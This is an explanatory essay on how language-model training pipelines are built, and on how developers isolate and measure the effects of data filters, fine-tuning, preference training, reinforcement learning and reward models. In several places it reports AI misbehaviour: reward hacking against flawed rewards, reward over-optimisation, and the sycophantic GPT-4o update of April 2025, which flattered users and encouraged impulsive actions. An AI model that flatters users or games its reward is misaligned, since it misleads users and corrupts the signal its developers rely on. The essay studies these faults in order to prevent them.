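# Isolating and intervening on components of AI training pipelines

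## What are the parts of a training pipeline, and what does it mean to change one alone?

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers adjust them in stages through a training pipeline, which consists of the ordered steps, data and scoring systems that turn an untrained network into a released model. Each identifiable part of the pipeline is a component, such as a rule that removes web pages from the training data or a network that scores answers.

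Components matter to AI safety because a fault in a finished model, such as flattering users or explaining how to do something dangerous, often starts in one of them. The developer would like to find and repair that component without changing the rest of the model. Whether that works depends on how separate the components are, and people use "separate" in more than one sense.

### From web pages to a released model

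Few developers describe their pipelines in enough detail for an outsider to follow them. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) from every stage.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network starts from random parameters and learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across trillions of tokens. Data filters determine which text it trains on. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Blocklists removed spam and adult sites, simple rules removed pages that were too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and a small classifier removed pages in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion documents, which deduplication cut to 9.7 billion. Two more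 classifiers sorted these into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and the team chose how much to take from each of the 480 resulting bins. The final mix, about three quarters of it web pages, held 5.9 trillion tokens. Training on this mix produces a base checkpoint, which can continue a text but has had little training in answering requests.

Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller, selected dataset. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning similar to the data used in later stages. Further training on long documents increased the length of text the model can handle. The output is again a base checkpoint.

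Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. The smaller version of Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, learned from about 2.3 million examples, many with responses written by other developers' models. Preference training uses comparisons between responses. For each of 200,000 prompts, the Olmo team paired a preferred response from a strong model with a rejected one from a much weaker model. It then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model.

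The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes its own responses, or rollouts, a scoring system rates them, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. RL for Olmo 3 Think used about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked answers to mathematics problems, ran code against tests and verified that responses followed stated constraints, while another language model scored responses in open-ended conversation. The inputs to RL are a checkpoint, prompts and scoring systems, and the output is the released model.

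Other teams divide the work differently. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon recipe that starts with SFT and continues with seven rounds of RL, moving from reasoning and coding through tool use to open-ended quality. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) places a distillation stage between SFT and RL, in which the student model writes responses and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for each token.

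### The reward model

A program can check a sum but not tone or helpfulness, so developers often train a reward model to score qualities like these. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, the score $r(x,y)$. It is trained on preferences between responses. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which the SFT model writes two responses to the same prompt and a human annotator marks the better one. The preferred response is written $y_w$ and the other $y_l$.

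The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to preferences:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the scores under which the recorded preferences are most probable, which means minimising the loss

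$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of compared pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over them.

This loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The loss also gives no direct evidence about responses unlike any in $\mathcal{D}$, and a particular SFT model wrote the responses in $\mathcal{D}$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the generation of preference data as a separate stage, which is useful because the language model's earlier training affects the reward model through this data.

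### What reinforcement learning optimises

RL also needs a limit on how far the model may go in pursuit of the score. The policy $\pi$ is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier version from which it starts, usually the SFT model. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

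The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours responses that are rare under the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) instead uses $\beta$ for the weight of the reward, so a large value has the opposite meaning.

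*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had training data and where the language is still of reasonable quality. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that replacing the learned reward model with a program that checks answers changes only the source of $r$ in the formula.

The objective has an exact solution, which *FestDPO* (2026) derives. For each prompt, define

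$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. For that prompt, substituting this definition into the objective gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is at most zero, reaching zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$.

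Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe this as an exponential tilt of the starting distribution. The tilt multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its score. The factors are all close to 1 when $\beta$ is large, so little changes, but when $\beta$ is small even slight differences in score change the probabilities a lot. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its score. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) says that training of this kind "reweights responses already supported by the base AI".

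Real training only approximates this optimum, and some teams drop the KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues removed it from Olmo 3's RL because it restricts the updates, and saw no instability as a result. Without the penalty, the formula no longer describes where training is heading. The starting model still matters, though, because RL can only reinforce responses the model happens to write.

### Three senses of "separate"

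Some components are separate artefacts, meaning files or networks that someone can open and test without the rest of the pipeline. Reward models are an example, as is Olmo 3's quality classifier, which anyone can download and run on any web page. What SFT teaches a model is not a separate artefact, because it exists only as a change to parameters that pretraining had already set and that RL will alter again. Separate artefacts can also come from the same data. Versions of WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, supplied positive examples for Olmo 3's quality classifier and prompts for its SFT, DPO and RL stages, so a flaw in WildChat could affect all four components.

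A component may also be separately changeable, meaning that the developer can alter it and rerun the pipeline with the rest held fixed. The main obstacle is the time and compute a rerun takes. The larger Olmo 3 Think model took about 47 days for pretraining, mid-training and the long-document run, and about 9 days for all later stages. Changing the reward in the final stage requires rerunning only that stage, whereas changing the web filter requires rerunning all of them.

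Finally, a component may be separate in effect, meaning that a change to it has the same result whatever state the other parts are in. Developers rely on this when they test a repair in one version of a pipeline and ship it in another. A component can lack this property even if it is its own artefact and can be changed separately.

A reward model, which sits in one file and is easy to swap, shows why. Suppose the old one scores flattering and plain answers alike, and the new one gives flattering answers one point more. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of flattery by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4. If the reference model flatters in 10% of its answers, the trained policy will flatter in 45%, and if the reference model flatters in 1%, the trained policy will flatter in 7%. The same swap adds 35 percentage points in one pipeline and 6 in the other, and the difference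 comes entirely from the reference model, which the swap did not change.

Bhalla and colleagues argue from the same dependence that if a trait is too rare after SFT, later training is almost certain to fail to instil it without damaging other abilities. Chang and colleagues found a milder dependence in their pipeline, where RL for instruction following brought larger gains when it started from the checkpoint after reasoning RL than from the SFT checkpoint. They also warn that putting a stage early does not protect its gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters.

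### What "everything else fixed" leaves open

Some of a pipeline's later data depend on its earlier parts, so "holding the rest fixed" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a developer changes the SFT data in a pipeline with a reward model. The old SFT model generated the answer pairs used to train that reward model. The developer can keep those pairs, but then the new policy trains against a reward model fitted to the old model's answers. Or the developer can have the new SFT model generate new pairs for annotators to judge, but then the reward model changes too.

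Keeping the old data isolates the effect that passes through the model's own parameters, while regenerating the data measures what would happen if the developer adopted the change permanently. Both approaches are legitimate but can give different answers, so a reported effect is hard to interpret unless the team also says which data it regenerated.

The Olmo 3 project used both conventions. Its preference pairs came from outside models, so a change to SFT would leave them as they were. To choose RL prompts for the smaller model, the team had the starting checkpoint answer each prompt eight times and dropped the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time, so a different starting checkpoint would have left a different list. For the larger model, the team started from the smaller model's list to save time and computing power. In one comparison, the SFT model did about equally well after RL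 whether the team had filtered the prompts with that model or with the DPO model. Rollouts can't be held fixed because the policy has to write them afresh in every run, so in RL part of the training data always changes along with the model.

### Interaction

Two changes can be separate in effect to a greater or lesser degree. Their interaction is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects, and it measures how far they are from being fully separate. In an invented example, a developer is considering new fine-tuning data (change A) and a new reward signal (change B), trains four versions of the model, and counts how often each shows some unwanted behaviour.

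| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 10% | 12% |
| With A | 11% | 25% |

Change A alone adds 1 point and change B alone adds 2. If the effects simply added up, the version with both would show the behaviour in 13% of its answers. The actual figure is 25%, so the interaction is 12 points. In symbols, with $p$ for the rate in each version,

$$I = p_{AB} - p_A - p_B + p_0$$

A negative value would mean that the two changes overlap or partly cancel. In this example most of the harm comes from the interaction, and a developer who tested each change alone would have seen a rise of at most 2 points.

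The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it, such as percentage points or odds. Rewards multiply odds at the optimum, so two reward terms that are independent in the formula can still have effects that don't add in percentage points. This does not explain the jump in the table, because multiplying the odds predicts 13.2%, barely different from the 13% predicted by adding percentage points.

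Ettinger and colleagues ran an experiment with this design on the smaller Olmo 3 model, with DPO and RL as the two changes. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the SFT model scored 67.8. DPO alone raised the score by 7.3 points and RL alone by 2.9. Together they raised it by 5.6 points, while adding the separate effects would give 10.2, so the interaction is −4.6 points. RL improved the model that had only had SFT, but lowered the score of the model that had also had DPO by 1.7 points. Repeated evaluations on this benchmark typically vary by about 0.3 points, so measurement noise is an unlikely explanation, although that figure does not cover chance differences between training runs. Each RL run also used prompts filtered using its own starting model, so the two runs differed in data as well as in starting point.

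A case from a deployed product is harder to interpret. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small training changes independently and then combines them into one model. This update combined a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

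That account is consistent with an interaction between the changes but does not establish one. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so the separate tests could have missed several small increases that added up when the changes were combined. Distinguishing the two explanations would require sycophancy scores for each change alone and for the combination, and OpenAI's post does not include any.

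The difficulty of changing one part alone predates today's language models. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google named it the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper on maintaining prediction systems. A model learns the weights of its inputs jointly, so a change in one input can alter the weights of all the others. They applied the same principle to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection. They also warned that building a system from separate models may not avoid the problem. When a system combines the predictions of several models, improving one can make the whole system less accurate if its remaining errors overlap more with those of the other models. As a partial remedy, they suggested freezing a version of any input that another system produces, though the frozen version can become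 outdated.

The rule is too strong to guide a decision if taken literally. It doesn't specify how large an effect will be, and some changes do very little, as the swap of prompt filters in Olmo 3 shows. To measure an interaction between changes, a developer has to train a model with those changes combined, and each additional candidate change doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten candidate changes make 1,024 possible pipelines, and testing the baseline and each change alone covers eleven of them.

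## How do developers measure what one stage contributes?

Testing every combination of ten changes would require training 1,024 pipelines, so developers rely on a few runs and take two kinds of measurement. The one that takes less compute is a before-and-after difference, which is the score of the checkpoint that leaves a stage minus the score of the checkpoint that enters it. The other comes from an ablation, a rerun with one component removed or replaced and everything else held fixed. An ablation requires at least one extra training run, but it shows how the released model would have differed without the component.

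The chat scores of the 32-billion-parameter (32B) Olmo 3 Think show why the distinction matters. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, Ettinger and colleagues report 69.1 after SFT and 78.6 after DPO. The score then fell to 74.2 after RL and to 69.1 after a longer RL run, released as Olmo 3.1. DPO added 9.5 points by the before-and-after difference, yet the last model scores the same as the SFT checkpoint. DPO may still have helped, since RL without it could have ended below 69.1, but only a rerun without DPO would show whether it did.

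### Running an ablation

The developer starts from a checkpoint saved just before the component is first used and trains two versions from it, one with the original component and one with the change. This way, the developer runs the earlier training only once. Both versions then go through every later stage with the same data, code and settings. Comparing them before those stages would give the wrong answer whenever a later stage erases or enlarges the difference.

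Developers need to rerun the original version too, even if a finished model already exists. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's predecessor OLMo 2, takes a treated model and a control through SFT, DPO and RL. Its SFT code averaged the training loss, while the Allen Institute's original run summed it. Because both models used the average, this discrepancy can't explain a difference between them. It might have if the released OLMo 2 had served as the control. The two runs still didn't match exactly, because one of the treated model's RL stages ran on GPUs with more memory.

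Chang and colleagues tested one setting of their RL method while training Rufus-Air to answer questions by searching the web. The method compares each rollout's reward with the average for the same question, and the setting controls whether the difference is then divided by the spread of the rewards. Two runs differed only in that setting. The run without the division scored higher at every point they compared, with scores of 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions, against 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it.

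Comparing two versions of a stage is sometimes not enough to explain why their results differ. Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the instruction data in mid-training should include the special markers that separate turns in a chat. With the markers, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.4 to 0. A third version kept the chat layout but used ordinary text for the markers, and it scored 46.0, so the layout had not caused the drop. The model had started to write the special markers into its answers, which interfered with the program that extracts the final number. A developer who looked only at the score would have concluded that the data had made the model unable to do arithmetic.

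The last step is to repeat both versions with several random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements such as the order of the data. If single runs vary with standard deviation $s$ and each version has $n$ runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With $s = 1$ point and one run each, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a gain of 2 points is weak evidence. With five runs each, it falls to 0.6 points.

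Repeating a training stage with a different random seed can change a score by about one point. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training for the 32B model twice with different seeds, and the two checkpoints scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics. Evaluation adds more noise. When the team scored the same models three times, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.2 on MMLU, a much larger test of general knowledge. Published error figures often cover only evaluation noise, because repeating an evaluation takes much less compute than repeating the training.

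### What small trials can predict

Developers run most ablations at reduced scale. To choose data for mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues ran what they call microanneals. They mixed 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text, continued training a checkpoint on the mixture, and compared the result with a checkpoint trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. A microanneal uses a tenth as much data as the full stage, so the team could run 80 of them for mathematics. They then put promising datasets through an integration test, which consisted of a full-length run on a candidate mixture followed by a quick round of SFT.

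Trials like these are good at finding large effects and their side effects. In a smaller microanneal, synthetic reasoning data raised the GSM8K score from 18.4 to 26.8 and lowered the MMLU score from 55.2 to 53.7. Full-length runs showed the same trade-off between mathematics and general knowledge. The trials are less reliable for measuring the size of an effect, which depends on how much of the data is used. CraneCode, a set of rewritten Python programs, raised the score on a programming test by 5.0 points in a trial with 5 billion tokens of it and by 13.5 points in a trial with 12.5 billion.

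Very small models do no better than chance on many benchmarks, so better data may not change their scores. The Olmo team therefore measured the negative log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, in bits per byte of the answer's text. If better data raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model still almost always fails, but the total for that answer, before dividing by its length, falls from about 20 bits to 10.

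Findings also do not always carry over between stages or model sizes. The topic proportions that the team had optimised for pretraining brought no improvement in mid-training. Averaging the parameters of the two 32B mid-training runs produced a model that scored 69.7 in mathematics, well above the score of either run, although early experiments with the 7B model had shown no similar gain.

RL trials are even harder to interpret. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a report from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, describes the post-training of Qwen3-8B-base, an open model. The ZTE team compared RL settings on 10,000 prompts before a full run on 53,000. Its SFT model averaged 60.99 over eleven benchmarks. Seven of the eight small trials finished below that, while the full run reached 61.85. Alone, the trials would have suggested that RL does not help. They may still have ranked the settings correctly, but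 most of the gaps were under a point, and each setting had only one score. Training only on hard prompts scored higher than the other ways of selecting prompts, but the team did not use that selection in the full run, so its advantage remains untested at scale.

### What three open recipes found, stage by stage

Rufus-Air has the longest pipeline of the three. Chang and colleagues report how much scores changed after each RL stage, mostly on benchmarks the stage was meant to improve. The table gives one benchmark per stage.

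| Stage, in order | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning RL | GPQA (science questions) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding RL | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction-following RL | Multi-challenge (instructions over several turns) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | MCP-Atlas (use of software tools) | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified (repair of real software) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
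| Search agent | BrowseComp (web research) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RL against a learned reward model | Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Each stage improved its target, but not every gain lasted. The released model scores 65.6 on SWE-bench Verified, the same score as before the coding-agent stage. Two more stages followed that one, and nobody measured the benchmark between them, so the loss can't be traced to either. The GPQA score was 73.5 after reasoning RL and 67.9 after coding RL, and the report gives two scores for the next checkpoint, 71.1 and 73.4. Since those two scores differ by 2.3 points, it is unclear how much of the 5.3-point gain credited to reasoning RL is real.

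The table omits SFT because Chang and colleagues compared their SFT checkpoint with GLM-4.5-Air, the official release built on the same base model. Their checkpoint scored 24 points higher on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, and 6 points lower on GPQA. Because this compares two training recipes, it doesn't isolate what SFT adds to the base model.

*NebulaExp-8B* has the same difficulty. It reports gains of 5.98 points from SFT and 0.86 from RL, but the SFT gain is measured from 55.01, the score of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. Qwen3-8B is the finished model that Qwen's own developers built from the same base. More than half of the SFT gain, 3.3 points, comes from a 35.9-point rise on one logic-puzzle benchmark, ZebraLogic, and ZTE cautions that some of the team's training examples may resemble those puzzles. The RL figure averages gains and losses, including a 3.9-point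 rise in instruction following and a 2.9-point fall on another logic benchmark. One of the largest effects came from removing the 7.1% of examples in one SFT set whose answers failed verification, which raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 7.1 points.

In Olmo 3, mid-training helped mathematics most. It raised the 7B base model's score from 23.5 to 59.8 with less than 2% of the training tokens, and the 32B model's from 48.4 to 69.7. The long-document stage that followed lowered those scores by 5.4 and 8.3 points, respectively. Later, DPO and RL had opposite effects on some skills. In the 32B Think model, DPO lowered the score on IFEval, a test of exact instruction following, from 83.9 to 80.6, and RL then raised it to 89.0.

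Because the Allen Institute released every checkpoint, outsiders have measured qualities that its own benchmarks left out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high through RL. The researchers then trained the SFT checkpoint on one part of the preference data at a time. Training on pairs that combined a strong model's answer with a weak one's produced more sycophancy than training on pairs chosen by a GPT judge. A stage can therefore improve most benchmark scores and still introduce a fault, and testing parts of its data separately can help locate the source.

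Stage names can also mislead. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which compares 13 of the 7B checkpoints, notes that SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the Olmo 3 Think SFT checkpoint, so the difference between the base model and the Instruct SFT checkpoint covers two rounds of SFT. The study also runs the Think checkpoints with their written reasoning suppressed, to separate the effect of training on the parameters from the effect of reasoning at length before answering.

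### Why Rufus-Air runs its learned reward last

In reward hacking, a policy raises its reward without doing the task any better. The longer it trains against a flawed reward, the more flaws it can exploit. Chang and colleagues therefore ordered their RL stages largely by how easy the reward is to exploit. A learned reward model that scores open-ended quality is much easier to exploit than a program that checks a mathematical answer, so the stage that uses it comes last and the policy trains on it only briefly. Instruction-following RL came early even though a language model judged some of its responses. The policy was already close to what the task required, and the team saw no serious hacking in that stage.

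Their trials justify some caution about this reward model. With prompts from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Unfiltered prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF, damaged coding and instruction following. The final run used a filtered version of HH-RLHF and a penalty on long answers, and the other benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points.

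None of this shows whether the stage's position matters, because the team did not report a run that used the learned reward earlier. The team says its order worked but does not claim it is the best. Putting the stage last also has a drawback, because no later stage can correct the reward model's errors.

### A contribution depends on what is already there

Suppose a pipeline scores 50 at baseline, 60 with change A, 58 with change B and 62 with both. A developer who adds A first will report gains of 10 points from A and 2 from B, while one who adds B first will report 8 from B and 4 from A. Both sets of figures are correct, and both sum to 12. That is 6 points less than the 18 expected from adding the separate gains, an interaction of −6, because their effects partly overlap.

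The ZTE team ranked mathematics examples by four measures, including length and entropy, which is high when text is hard for a model to predict. Choosing examples by entropy alone gave a 2024 AIME score 5.8 points above Qwen3-8B's. Dropping entropy from the combination of all four measures lowered the score by only 0.8 points, which *NebulaExp-8B* attributes to entropy's overlap with length. A team that had run only the removal test might have concluded that entropy was nearly useless.

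Whole stages can also overlap in what they contribute. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tracks factual accuracy across the training stages of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B. DPO increased the number of claims that the evidence supported and the number of refusals, and RL raised the share of claims that were supported. The researchers then trained the base model with SFT alone, on answers rewritten to match what the model already knew, and got a higher share of supported claims than any official checkpoint. They leave open whether RL for factuality would improve this further. If it added little, whichever stage came first would get the credit for factual accuracy.

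One way to divide the credit is to average over all the orders in which the components could be added. This is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. With $n$ components, and $v(S)$ for the score of a pipeline that contains the set $S$,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big]$$

where $P_i$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in a given order. In the example, A receives $(10 + 4)/2 = 7$ and B receives $(8 + 2)/2 = 5$. The shares always sum to the total gain, here 12, and two components that behave identically receive the same share.

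The average is of limited use for decisions. A developer who already has A and is considering B needs to know that B adds 2 points there, not the average of 5, which B adds in no actual pipeline. A component that adds 10 points in one order and removes 10 in the other gets a share of zero, which hides the most important fact about it, that its effect reverses with the order. Calculating the average also requires an impractical number of pipelines. Rufus-Air's eight stages would require 256, and some would barely work, such as one that applies tool-use RL to a model that has never learned the format of a tool call.

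The formula also assumes that the score depends only on which components are present, but the order of the training stages can change the score too. Chang and colleagues found that instruction-following RL worked better after reasoning RL than directly after SFT. For components like these, $v(S)$ has no single value until the developer fixes the training order.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

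OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, and that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

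OpenAI has not published its reward weights, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the total reward is a primary reward plus $w$ times a score for agreeableness. A plain answer scores 0 on both. A flattering answer scores −1 on the primary reward and +2 on agreeableness, for a total of $-1 + 2w$. At first $w = 0$, so the flattering answer scores 1 point lower than the plain one. Two changes to training then each add 0.3 to $w$. Either change alone raises the flattering answer's total only to −0.4, but together they raise it to +0.2, which is higher than the plain answer's.

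Behaviour can change much more sharply than reward. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that flatters half the time, the trained policy flatters in 0.005% of answers at first, 1.8% with either change alone, and 88% with both. Testing each change separately would find only the 1.8% rate, which is easy to dismiss. The risk is easier to see in the reward margin against flattery, which either change alone cuts from 1 point to 0.4, so a second cut of the same size would give flattery the higher reward.

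OpenAI reviewed the combined model before launch. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which gives some users the new model and others the old one, users seemed to like the update. Such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used, so users' approval was weak evidence that the reward had done no harm. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

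The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI first explained the problem publicly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It published the account of combined changes and a weakened primary signal on 2 May.

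OpenAI then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its pre-deployment checks and committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds to block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, plan opt-in trials for some updates, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These measures apply mainly to the finished candidate. They make OpenAI more likely to stop a similar update, but it would still have to train versions that leave out some of the combined changes to learn which ones to remove.

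## Can a reward model be audited and repaired on its own?

OpenAI blamed its sycophantic update partly on a reward signal. Reward models are the easiest component for a developer to take out and examine, because a reward model sits in its own file and returns a number for any prompt and response. A developer can find out, without training a policy, that it scores flattery higher than plain answers. The natural next step is to correct the scores, check the corrected model on a test set and put it back into the pipeline.

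The weakness of this plan is that a reward model's test results may not hold for the responses that matter, which are those a policy writes after training against it. The developer tests the reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, so the responses it then writes, called the policy-induced distribution, may differ from those tested.

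### What a benchmark score predicts

The usual audit is a multiple-choice test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, exact instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier tests. In most areas, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the good one the highest score, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing.

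Questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, are graded by a different rule. The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets a higher grade if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would train a policy to answer "red" every time.

The best reward model in the comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following exact instructions, so even a leading reward model makes frequent errors in some areas.

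Malik and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing benchmarks, and had 113 reward models choose among them. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses, which is high enough to make the scores a good guide.

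The scores predicted RL results much less well. The team trained the same SFT model against 17 of the reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. Training with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised the average to about the DPO level. The benchmark could therefore be used to identify a poor reward model but not to rank the decent ones.

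Some reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all. They had been trained from a different starting model than the policy, typically Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Both descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 base, so a difference in post-training was enough to cause the problem. Results also fell, though less, when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in RL. Changing the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. Following this advice makes the reward model less independent, which reduces its appeal as a component.

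Best-of-N results carry over from the benchmark better than RL results do, partly because best-of-N can raise a response's probability only so far. A response can win only if it is among the 16 that the model writes, so best-of-16 can raise its probability by a factor of 16 at most. RL has no such limit. With the team's setting of $\beta = 0.05$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million, at the KL-regularised optimum. Real training stops far short of that, but it can still take the policy to responses that the SFT model almost never wrote and that no test set contains.

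*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after RL. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI had studied the underlying problem in a controlled setting. The problem is reward over-optimisation, in which further training against an imperfect reward makes the responses worse. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against those models. The scores from the trained reward models kept rising, while the score from the stand-in rose at first and then fell. Stopping earlier can help in that setting, because the reward model stays the same and the amount of training varies. When a developer edits the reward model, the edit itself can also lead the policy to produce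 new kinds of responses.

### Values that come from the base model

Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model, replacing the part that predicts tokens with one that outputs a score, and fine-tuning it on preferences. The reward model keeps some of the language model's abilities. Among the reward models Malik and colleagues trained, 7-billion-parameter ones built on Qwen were better at mathematics than 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama, in line with Qwen's strength in the subject.

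In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models also keep values from pretraining. They used exhaustive token search, which involves giving the reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scoring every token in its vocabulary as the response, and ranking the results. Because the search covers every possible one-token answer, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring ones without sampling.

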